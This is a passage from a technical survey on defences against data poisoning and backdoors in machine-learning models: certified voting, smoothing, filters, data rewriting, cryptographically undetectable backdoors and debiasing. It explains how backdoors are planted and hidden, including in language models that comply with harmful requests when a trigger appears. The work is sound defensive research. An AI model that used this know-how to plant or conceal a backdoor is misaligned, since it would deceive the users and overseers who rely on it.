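1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning data into a number, assigns each training example to one of k parts. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide the sum by k and use the remainder. The result depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example never moves another to a different part.
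2. The computer trains one model on each part. It first sorts the examples and fixes the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Every model votes on the label of a new input, and the label with the most votes wins. In a tie, the label with the lower class number wins.

An added or removed example changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If class c wins with n(c) votes, no combination of up to r additions and removals can change the answer, where

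r = ( n(c) − the largest value, over all other classes c′, of [ n(c′) + 1 if c′ < c, or n(c′) if c′ > c ] ) / 2, rounded down

Suppose 250 models vote, with 140 votes for class 3, 90 for class 7 and 20 for other classes. Class 3 wins ties with class 7 because it has the lower number, so r is (140 − 90)/2 = 25. After 25 changes the vote could be tied at 115 each, and class 3 would still win. If the two classes' counts were swapped, r would be (140 − 91)/2 = 24.5, rounded down to 24, because a 25th change could produce a tie that class 7 loses.

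Altering an example counts as one removal and one addition, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part. A certificate that covers 25 removals or additions therefore covers 12 altered examples.

Computing r doesn't require a clean copy of the data. If the developer's dataset contains at most r planted examples, removing them would leave the clean dataset, so training on that would have given the same answer.

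The certificate also covers backdoors, provided the trigger does not already fool a model trained on clean data (Wang and Feizi, 2023, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*). Suppose the trigger is a green square in the corner of a photograph. The certificate must be for the photograph with the square, since one for the original does not cover the altered version. It then shows that models trained on poisoned data, voting together, give the altered photograph the same answer as models trained on clean data would. If the clean models get it right despite the square, the poisoned ones do too.

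### How many changes the vote withstands

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The last column of the table gives the number of additions and removals against which half of the test images had a correct, certified answer.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy without attack | Certified changes |
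|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

On CIFAR-10, nine changes are only 0.018% of the training set, and even this protection lowers accuracy a lot. Shumailov and colleagues reached 90.5% accuracy on the same dataset with an ordinary network, about 20 percentage points more than the 50 voting models.

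With k models, a certificate can never exceed k/2, so adding models raises the limit but leaves each model less training data. The 3,000 MNIST models learn from about 20 digits each. Individually they are right 49.5% of the time, but their vote is right 93.4% of the time. Photographs need more data per model. On CIFAR-10, which consists of photographs, going from 50 models to 250 weakened the individual models so much that the certificate shrank.

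Certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn features from all the images without their labels, and use its own part of the data only for the labels. With this method, predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 test images withstood 392 wrong labels, at an accuracy of 89.0%. In telling ones from sevens, every correct answer withstood 5,952 wrong labels out of 13,007. The images of ones and sevens probably form two clear clusters even without labels, so the labels are needed only to identify which cluster is which. None of these certificates covers an attacker who can add or alter images.

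*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) improves on the vote by using each example in several models. It splits the data into k × d parts and trains k × d models on d parts each. Each model still sees 1/k of the data, and each example still influences 1/k of the models, but the proof can now account for how those models voted. If 80% of the models that use a certain part vote for the winner and 10% for the runner-up, corrupting all of those models narrows the lead by at most 1 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.7 units, where a unit is 1/k of all votes. The original proof has to assume 2 units.

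The share of test images with certified correct answers rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, without loss of accuracy on clean data. This improvement requires d times as many models. Wang and Feizi also mention Run-off Election, a later method that votes in two stages and can raise the certificates of both earlier methods.

### Certificates from random training

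Randomised smoothing trains each model on a random subset of the examples instead of a fixed part of the data, and may also add noise to the examples' pixels or labels. Its answer is the one that models trained this way would give most often. A few malicious examples have little effect because most of the models never train on them.

For example, suppose each run draws 100 times from 60,000 images, 100 of which are malicious. A run draws no malicious image with probability (1 − 100/60,000)^100, or 84.6%. The attack can therefore affect at most 15.4% of the runs, and an answer that leads by more than 30.7 percentage points is safe.

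Noise lowers this requirement if the attacker can alter each image only slightly, because it blurs the difference between the original image and the altered one. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, give a general method for combining subsets and noise. In a simple case with Gaussian noise on the pixels, the attack can shift the probability of any answer by at most

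sum over s of [ probability that a run draws s malicious images × (2Φ(√s × distance / (2 × noise)) − 1) ]

Here, "distance" is how far an altered image can be from its original, "noise" is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the Gaussian probability used earlier. With a distance of 1 and noise of 0.5, the possible shift in the example falls from 15.4 to 10.7 points, and the lead needed falls to 21.4 points.

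Rose and Oprea could only estimate the probabilities by repeated training, so they trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. In one test, the attacker could alter training images and the test image by a distance of up to 1, but could not change labels. On the task of telling ones from sevens, more than 45% of test images had certified correct answers with 2% of the training images altered. An earlier smoothing method, which adds noise to the whole training set without drawing subsets, gave no useful guarantees when more than 0.5% of the training images were altered.

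This is a clear improvement, but 45% is low for a task with two answers, since a rule that always answered "one" would be right about half the time under any attack. The permitted alterations are also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn one pixel from black to white, a distance of 1. A typical trigger, a white three-by-three-pixel square on a black background, has a distance of 3. On MNIST, noise gave almost no advantage over random subsets alone once the permitted distance reached 2.

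Random methods also have a small chance of issuing a false certificate, which Levine and Feizi's vote avoids. According to Wang and colleagues, the vote also did better on CIFAR-10, certifying correct answers for over 46% of test images against ten planted examples, compared with less than 40% for earlier methods based on random subsets. Some of those earlier methods, however, covered a somewhat broader threat model.

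Differential privacy, which researchers developed to protect personal data, can also provide certificates. It adds randomness to training so that no single example has much influence on the result. For any two datasets A and B that differ in one example, and any set S of outcomes, it requires

P(outcome in S after training on A) ≤ exp(ε) × P(outcome in S after training on B) + δ

A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee, and δ allows for a small chance of failure. If δ is zero, changing m examples can multiply or divide a probability by at most exp(mε). Suppose the right answer has a probability of 90% and the next most likely one 5%. The right answer is guaranteed to stay the most likely if m is below ln(0.90/0.05)/(2ε). That allows up to 14 changed examples when ε = 0.1, but only one when ε = 1.

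Private training limits the influence of every example, including rare ones that are useful. If Feldman is right that a network must memorise such examples to be accurate, private training reduces accuracy mainly on rare kinds of input. This fits the warning in *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) that private training can have discriminatory effects.

### Following every possible training run

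Sosnin and colleagues certify a single model trained by gradient descent, without an ensemble or added randomness. They track the lowest and highest values each weight could take. At every step, they calculate how far the poisoned examples in the batch could push each weight, and widen its range accordingly. The final ranges contain every model the attack could have produced. If all of those models give the same answer to an input, that answer is certified.

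Suppose a batch has 1,000 examples, ten of them poisoned, the learning rate is 0.1, and training clips each example's gradient to between −1 and 1. Poisoning an example can change its gradient by at most 2, so together the ten can shift a weight by up to 0.1 × 10 × 2/1,000 = 0.002 per step. Over 100 steps this adds up to 0.2 in either direction. The full calculation gives wider ranges, because once the weights are uncertain, the gradients of clean examples are uncertain too. It also assumes the worst case for all weights at once, which a single attack can rarely achieve. The guarantees therefore weaken as models grow.

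In one test, Sosnin and colleagues started with a network that had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons and was already trained on eye scans. They retrained only its last layer, on batches of 6,000 images that might contain false labels. Certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch could be false. The method did much worse against backdoors. Even without any poisoning, certified accuracy fell below 50% when the attacker could change each pixel value of the test image by 0.009.

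They also compared their method with Levine and Feizi's voting defense against false labels on MNIST. Their own certificates took seconds to compute, while training the 3,000 voting models took about 20 hours. But the voting defense gave stronger guarantees in every case they tested.

Ranges that are too wide can make a safe model look unsafe. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid this by computing the worst possible attack exactly. They express the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. The solver searches for damaging attacks while lowering a proven upper limit on the damage any attack could do, and the answer is exact once the worst attack found reaches that limit.

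This is feasible only for very small problems. The models had a single linear layer, and the datasets had 80 to 320 training examples. With 100 artificial data points, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only if the attacker changed fewer than six labels. For larger attacks, it still gave a valid upper bound on the damage. The earlier range-based methods could certify nothing on such small datasets. The certificates also assume fixed starting weights and a fixed data order.

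### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

On difficult tasks, all of these methods certify robustness to only small numbers of changes. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) suggest that this is partly unavoidable. Suppose the best possible learner needs n clean examples to classify a certain input correctly. They conjecture that with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The conjecture assumes that the attacker can add and remove examples and knows the distribution of the clean data. Intuitively, if more than one example in n is poisoned, a random sample of n examples will probably include a poisoned one.

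They proved this relationship for three types of problem:

- **Naming known clusters.** The learner can already sort inputs into k clusters and only has to learn each cluster's label. It needs on the order of k examples, and poisoning about 1/k of the data defeats any defence.
- **Memorising unrelated inputs.** There are m possible inputs, and the label of one reveals nothing about the others. The learner needs on the order of m examples, and the fatal share is about 1/m.
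- **Separating Gaussian classes.** There are k equally common classes with the same round, bell-shaped spread. Let Δ measure how clearly the two classes nearest to the input differ in their distance from it. The learner needs on the order of k/Δ examples, and the fatal share is about Δ/k.

The second case shows why rare inputs are so hard to protect. When a network has to rely on a single training example, changing that example is enough to change its prediction.

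A more general argument, similar to Kearns and Li's proof, supports the conjecture. Suppose two possible data distributions differ by a total variation distance of 1%, meaning that the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point. A learner needs on the order of 100 examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can make them indistinguishable by changing 1% of the data on average. The number of examples the learner needs is therefore inversely related to the share the attacker must change.

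If the conjecture holds, voting is close to the best possible defence. A developer could divide the data into parts of roughly n examples, train N/n fairly accurate models, and get a certificate proportional to N/n. Stronger certificates would then have to come from learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on varied copies of each image, for example with changed colours or angles. The certified number of changes roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB, at similar accuracy.

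The conjecture also implies that a good defence could tolerate more poisoned examples as the dataset grows. Ordinary training does not seem to gain this protection, since 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size that Souly and colleagues tested.

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that the conjecture can be far too pessimistic about attackers who can only add examples and want to raise the overall error. They used the best known attacks on linear classifiers, adding malicious examples equal to 3% of the training data. The error rate rose by less than 4 percentage points for some pairs of handwritten digits, but by over 30 points for a set of emails. They also proved that, for simple Gaussian data, a task resists such attacks if the classes are far apart and vary little,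 and if the attacker can add only a small range of examples. These results do not contradict the conjecture, which concerns a stronger attacker and the answer to a single input.

They also point out that n is usually unknown. Wang and Feizi report some evidence that N/n predicts how many voting models a dataset can support without losing accuracy, so experiments may give a rough estimate of n. But the conjecture does not specify its constant factor, so a developer who knew n exactly still could not calculate how many poisoned examples are safe.

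### What a certificate leaves open

A developer rarely knows how many examples an attacker has planted, and a certificate that covers nine changes guarantees nothing if there are ten. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have controlled about 40,000 LAION images for $60. Covering that many would take at least 80,000 voting models. An attacker may also do something the threat model excludes, such as tampering with the training software. When Sosnin and colleagues certified only the last layer of a network, they had to assume that nobody had poisoned the earlier layers.

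Certificates also do not protect against bias in the clean data. They show that an attack cannot change an answer, so if the clean data lead a model to reject qualified applicants from one group, a certificate can apply to those rejections too. Voting can even enlarge a skew, for the same reason that choosing the most likely answer does. If 60% of the models approve each of a set of similar applicants, the vote approves all of them. Accuracy may also fall for small groups, because with 50 models, a group of 100 people has only about two members in each model's training data.

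Text is harder to certify than labels. Models asked to write a story will almost never produce the same one, so no story wins a majority. The models could instead vote on each next token. If every vote in a text were certified against r changes to the training data, the whole text would be too, because the first token would stay the same, the second would then follow the same context, and so on. But a single close vote would reduce the certificate for the whole text to almost nothing, even if the competing words meant the same thing.

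For language models, the main drawback of voting may be lost ability rather than added computation. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, on about 260 billion tokens. Certifying answers against 250 added documents would take at least 500 models, each trained on about 520 million tokens. By the guideline of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough data for a model with 26 million parameters. Training all 500 would take about 1/500 of the computation used for the original model, since each would have 1/500 of the parameters and 1/500 of the data. But even if they voted unanimously, such small models could do far less than the original.

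Experiments with images show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Wang and Feizi trained voting models on 1.28 million photographs, using narrower models when they trained more of them. Training 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network. At the smaller of two batch sizes, the 16 models took 119 seconds to classify 50,000 images, while the large network took 15. With 16 models, no certificate could cover more than eight changes to the training data.

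## Why inspecting data or weights cannot rule out a backdoor

Inspection is an alternative to certified training that takes less computation. A developer can search the training data for planted examples, or search the trained network for signs of a backdoor. These searches often catch known attacks, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that there is no backdoor. A planted pattern can look like an ordinary feature of the data, and someone who controls the training can hide a backdoor that no practical test would reveal.

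### Hats and tennis balls

Many data filters treat planted examples as outliers. Statisticians can reliably remove outliers when they know roughly how clean data are distributed, for example along a bell curve, but nobody can describe the distribution of photographs this way. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without such a description, a trigger is indistinguishable from the features that a dataset already contains.

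Researchers pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels stayed correct and the pictures were plausible, but a network trained on them tended to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a photograph of something else. The researchers also got a network to answer "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else, without changing the training data.

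An innocently collected dataset with many photographs of cats in hats could look exactly the same as the poisoned one. A filter that uses only the data would have to treat both alike, so it would either miss the attack or throw away genuine photographs.

Every filter therefore relies on some assumption about the clean data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues find four common ones, each of which can fail:

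- Planted examples stand apart from clean ones in the network's internal representations. Attackers who know about the filter can design examples that do not.
- The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch. A hat does not fit this description.
- Planted examples do not help the network classify clean ones. They may well help if their labels are correct.
- Features that are common in the clean data are enough for good accuracy. Levine and Feizi's voting method needs this, but networks also rely on rare features, as Feldman's work on memorisation suggests.

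### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be a network's average score for the given label on examples with a certain feature, when k of its training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature at k is

g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the effect of one more training example. If 100 planted examples raise the score from −5 to 5, the average strength is 0.1. A working backdoor must have high strength at some k, because the score is low without planted examples and high with all of them. And if a natural feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make an even better trigger, so a filter would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

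To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. From the results, they estimated how much each training image affects the network's score on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly support one another, removed the images that appeared most often in such groups (usually the top 10%), and retrained.

The table shows accuracy on test images containing the trigger for four of the eight attacks tested. Activation clustering looks for outliers in a network's representations. Self-paced learning assumes that training on planted examples does not improve performance on clean ones.

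| Planted images | No filter | Activation clustering | Self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, false labels | 19.9% | 19.7% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| 5%, false labels | 10.7% | 10.8% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| 5%, correct labels | 41.9% | 51.1% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| 10%, correct labels | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The strongest-feature filter restored accuracy to at least 83% against all eight attacks, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Self-paced learning did slightly better against six of the attacks and much worse against the one in the last row, where its assumption probably failed.

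The strongest-feature assumption also failed once, against another attack in which 5% of the images were falsely labelled. The networks were trained on half of the dataset, which contained so many planted images that they learned the trigger completely. Adding one more planted image changed nothing, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Strength separated planted from clean images with a score of only 60.9, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the score to 99.3. But Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had planted, and a real defender would not know this.

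The filter also cannot show whether an attack took place, because a clean dataset has a strongest feature too, and the filter would remove the images that support it. And 100,000 training runs are feasible for a small image network but not for a large language model.

### Rewriting the training text

A defender can have a language model rewrite all the training data instead of searching it for planted text. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested this on fine-tuning data. For each training example, the method retrieves similar examples from a collection assumed to be harmless and shows them to the rewriting model as a guide. The new text is meant to keep the useful content but lose the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

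The experiments covered five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time on average without a defence, 40.2% with plain rewriting of the training data, and 30.7% when the rewriting model also saw harmless examples. The best other defence, which screens tokens as the finished model writes, reduced the average to 49.0%. In a timing test, that defence raised the total time for training and testing from 4.7 to 33.7 minutes, while rewriting raised it to 6.5 minutes. Training on the rewritten data did not lower the models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks.

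Rewriting also helped against poisoning without a trigger. When 100 of 5,000 training examples were malicious, the four models' average score for complying with harmful requests rose from 13% to 69% without rewriting, but only to 31% with it.

These reductions are useful, but an attacker who succeeds on almost a third of attempts still has a working backdoor. Halloran and Bhatt prove that showing the rewriting model harmless examples makes a harmless result more likely, but they do not prove how likely it is. Their experiments cover only fine-tuning. Rewriting a pretraining corpus would mean running a language model over trillions of tokens.

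*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that some poisoning survived all 11 data-level defences tested, and recommends examining the trained model as well.

### What "undetectable" means

Some people buy or download a finished network and never see its training data, so examining the model matters to them too. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train its loan classifier. The company secretly keeps a key, with which it can slightly alter any application, perhaps only the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The alteration can differ from one application to the next, so there may be no fixed trigger to look for.

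They call the backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test,

| P(test flags an altered model) − P(test flags an honest model) |

is negligibly small. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. Without this restriction, a defender could search through every possible key.

The definition has two versions. In the black-box version, the test can only submit inputs and observe the model's outputs. In the white-box version, it also receives the weights and the training data. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, the white-box version is stricter because its test can do everything a black-box test can and more.

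### Hiding a backdoor from queries

The black-box result uses digital signatures, which let a computer check whether a software update comes from its maker. The maker signs the update with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but producing a valid signature without the private key is practically impossible.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a malicious trainer can add a check for a digital signature to any classifier. If an input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it answers as before. An honest user will practically never submit a valid signature by accident, so the model's accuracy does not change. Finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original would require forging a signature.

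More queries would not help. If, for each input, exactly one string of 128 binary digits activates the backdoor, a tester who can only guess has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings to choose from. A tester who made a billion guesses per second for a hundred years would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding the right one.

Blocking known triggers does not help much either, because the trainer can sign new inputs, and seeing many signed inputs does not let anyone else do so. But signatures hide the backdoor only from people who are limited to querying the network. Someone who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

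### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models, random-feature networks. Their first-layer weights are random and fixed, and only the last layer is trained, as in the learner that Subramonian and colleagues analysed. One version, random Fourier features, takes the cosine of each random combination of the inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can run the prescribed algorithm on the client's unaltered data and tamper only with the random numbers it uses. The trainer draws them from a distribution that looks like random noise but contains a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can use it to change the model's answers. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. A second construction does the same for networks with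 one hidden layer of random weights, and depends on a different hard problem.

The theorem also limits attempts to prove that a network is robust, meaning that no slight change to an input can alter its answer. A sound proof method never approves a backdoored network, since slight changes do alter its answers. If the method is also efficient, it can only very rarely approve honest networks of the same kind, because otherwise it could be used to tell them apart from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out.

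However, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker without the key to the Fourier construction can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the backdoor. The key, though undetectable, therefore gives its owner no advantage over other attackers.

### From random features to deep networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided that developers obfuscate them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is unintelligible. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two equally long programs behave the same, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions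 apart.

A company might have an honest reason to obfuscate a network, such as protecting trade secrets or personal data. But known obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. The result is also less surprising because the honest networks in the comparison are unreadable too. A client who insisted on a readable network would not face this attack.

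*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to ordinary pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Nobody knows how the weights of a clean pretrained network are distributed, so it is unclear what the backdoored weights should resemble. The paper therefore compares the backdoored network with a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. Under certain conditions, the noise is too weak to change any answer, so the noisy copy is as clean as the original. Distinguishing the noisy copy from the backdoored network is then at least as hard as a statistical problem for which no efficient method is known.

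On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was above 93%. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across all the tests, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If half the networks are backdoored, they would be right about 56% of the time.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it does not establish that a backdoored network looks like one straight out of normal training. A cautious buyer could refuse any network with unexplained noise in its weights, but that would mean refusing clean ones too. The proof concerns the limit as layers become ever wider. In tests, the backdoor reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 points, and a buyer who knew the original accuracy might notice a loss near the top of that range.

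### When honest and altered networks are statistically close

The result of Bogdanov and colleagues also holds against tests with unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks that satisfy three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a random Gaussian matrix to produce a smaller set of m numbers, and training never changes this matrix.
2. The remaining layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. A small change in what they receive cannot cause a very large change in the output, and a small change in the output cannot come from a very large change in what they receive.
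3. The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The theorem does not apply to most networks in use, because they train their first layer. Its assumptions are still plausible. Random compression is a standard way to shrink data while roughly preserving distances, and some developers deliberately limit stretching to make networks more robust.

The backdoor produces an unusual kind of adversarial example, which is an input designed to make a model fail. In the familiar kind, a tiny change to an input causes a large change in the output. Here, a comparatively large change to the input leaves the output almost the same. The trainer has a secret list of numbers, z, and can add it to any input x so that

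‖M(x + z) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ

where M is the network, the bars measure distance and δ is very small. This could matter in a system that compares outputs to decide whether two inputs show the same thing. In a small demonstration, a photograph of an ankle boot and its altered version had much more similar outputs than two different photographs of ankle boots.

The trainer again changes only how the first layer's random numbers are drawn. If that layer compresses n numbers to m, the total variation distance between honest and altered networks is at most about √(m/n), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a bound of 0.1. Given a network equally likely to be honest or altered, even the best possible test would then judge correctly at most 55% of the time.

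This bound is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that comes close to it. In that respect the guarantee is weaker than the one for Fourier features, but more computing power does not improve the odds of detecting the backdoor.

A defender with unlimited computing power could find a suitable z by trying every possibility. Finding one would not prove tampering, because honestly trained networks of this kind almost certainly have one too. The malicious trainer differs only in knowing a suitable z, which nobody else can find efficiently. Inspecting the weights cannot show whether the network was tampered with, because they don't reveal whether the trainer knows such a z.

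### Which attacks the theorems cover

These theorems show that no efficient test can recognise every backdoor in every network. They assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, but much of modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions, so this is not a serious weakness. A more important limit is that they all involve a malicious trainer, who controls the random numbers or edits the weights directly. An attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's training data can do neither.

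Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoning could produce an undetectable backdoor in their sense, because poisoned examples often leave statistical traces in a network's representations. An attacker can sometimes avoid leaving those traces, which breaks the hidden assumptions of data filters. But an undetectable backdoor must evade every efficient test, including unknown ones, and none of these works proves that poisoning can produce one.

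Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a reason to think that poisoning is more limited. Call the rule that decides which inputs are triggers V. The argument has three steps:

1. The attacker's training data convey V only through labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without.
2. If training on m such examples produces a network that follows V on new inputs, the training procedure is itself a way to learn V from m examples.
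3. A defender with m similar examples can run the same procedure and obtain a network that recognises triggers about as well.

Poisoning can plant only rules that can be learned from examples, which excludes rules such as signature checks, and a defender can reconstruct any rule planted this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using one easily learned rule and one hard rule, each dependent on a secret key. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded with the easy rule, but neither did better than chance with the hard one.

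The proof covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. It assumes that the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same source, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger may have none. It also excludes attackers who use the secret rule to design the training inputs themselves. Although poisoning cannot create the perfect asymmetry of a digital signature, it may still be very hard to find in practice.

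A client can guard more directly against a malicious trainer who tampers only with random numbers by supplying those numbers and demanding a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also helps only if the client can specify the whole training procedure, which a client paying for expertise usually cannot do.

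### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to know whether a backdoor exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that clean a model whether or not it contains a backdoor, and compares this to washing hands without checking for germs.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some large limit as a clock does at twelve, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user can pick a random number u and have the program compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two results, which cancels out u. All three calculations are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), even if the program always gets x + y wrong. Repeating this with 101 different values of u and taking the most common answer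 cuts the chance of error to about 1%.

The same approach can work for a model if the true answers have a suitable structure. If they are close to a linear function of the inputs, the defender can calculate the answer for one input from the model's answers to several random inputs, each of which looks ordinary. An attacker may have corrupted the model's answer to that one input, but cannot have corrupted its answers to most ordinary inputs without visibly lowering its accuracy. The defender can do this by querying the model, without reading its weights.

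Goldwasser and colleagues prove such results for answers that are close to linear functions or polynomials. For another class, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. In each case, the output is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The assumptions are about the true answers and place no limit on how malicious the model can be.

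They also show that no method can do this without some assumption about the data. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs, let alone good answers to open-ended questions, have a structure this simple. They describe their work as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day help with real models.

Other ways of cleaning a model have fewer restrictions but weaker guarantees. One is to train the model further on clean data, but a malicious trainer can build signature backdoors that survive this. In experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, further training reduced the attack success rate much more in some networks than in others.

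A defender can also deal with each input as it arrives, as the LessWrong post *backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses. One method runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and combines the answers, in the hope that the noise will destroy the trigger. This works if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes can be. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it, for instance by corrupting the model's answers to all inputs near a chosen one. The self-correcting methods avoid this problem by querying the model on random inputs that are not close to the suspicious one.

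## What debiasing, testing and formal verification can show

A network without a backdoor can still have a bias learned from clean data. Debiasing methods can reduce such a bias considerably, but they need outside information about which cue is misleading or who belongs to which group. Tests and formal proofs can check the result if someone has first stated exactly what the network should do.

### Giving small groups more weight

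The simplest debiasing method is rebalancing, which means discarding or duplicating examples until each label is equally common in every group. Reweighting keeps all the examples but makes some count for more in the loss. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), a standard method of this kind, minimises

the largest value, over all groups, of [ average loss on the group ]

so training concentrates on whichever group currently has the worst results.

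*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods, including its own, POTER, on the bird and hair-colour tasks that Sagawa and colleagues used. It also tests them on CivilComments, where a model has to recognise toxic comments and can be misled by mentions of gender, religion or race.

| Task | Accuracy | Ordinary training | Group DRO | POTER |
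|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Worst group | 62.6% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| | Average | 97.3% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Hair colour | Worst group | 47.7% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| | Average | 94.9% | 92.6% | 91.2% |
| Comments | Worst group | 58.6% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| | Average | 92.1% | 89.9% | 89.9% |

These gains are large compared with the few points of average accuracy lost. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but POTER needs them only for a small validation set. It builds a reference collection, mainly from validation examples that contradict the misleading cue, and calculates how well each training example fits that collection. An example's weight is proportional to e^(−f/τ), where f is higher for a poor fit and τ controls how much the weights differ. Judging by the group sizes in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), the two minority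 groups of birds make up 5% of the training images but get about 36% of the total weight.

Wrong labels can undo much of the gain from debiasing. When Jo and colleagues changed 30% of the bird labels at random, Group DRO's accuracy on the worst group fell to 52.2%, while POTER's was still 85.3%. They attribute the difference to Group DRO's reliance on the loss, which is high for mislabelled examples too. When they changed 60% of the labels in the minority groups only, POTER still reached 78.3%, but a method that corrects labels by comparing similar examples reached 7.5%. Most of the training labels in those groups were then wrong, so the correct answers had to come from another source, here the clean validation set.

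A good benchmark score may also fail to carry over to slightly different data. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most methods became notably less accurate on the group of birds they classified least accurately when the mix of species within the minority group changed.

### Balanced data can still lead to amplification

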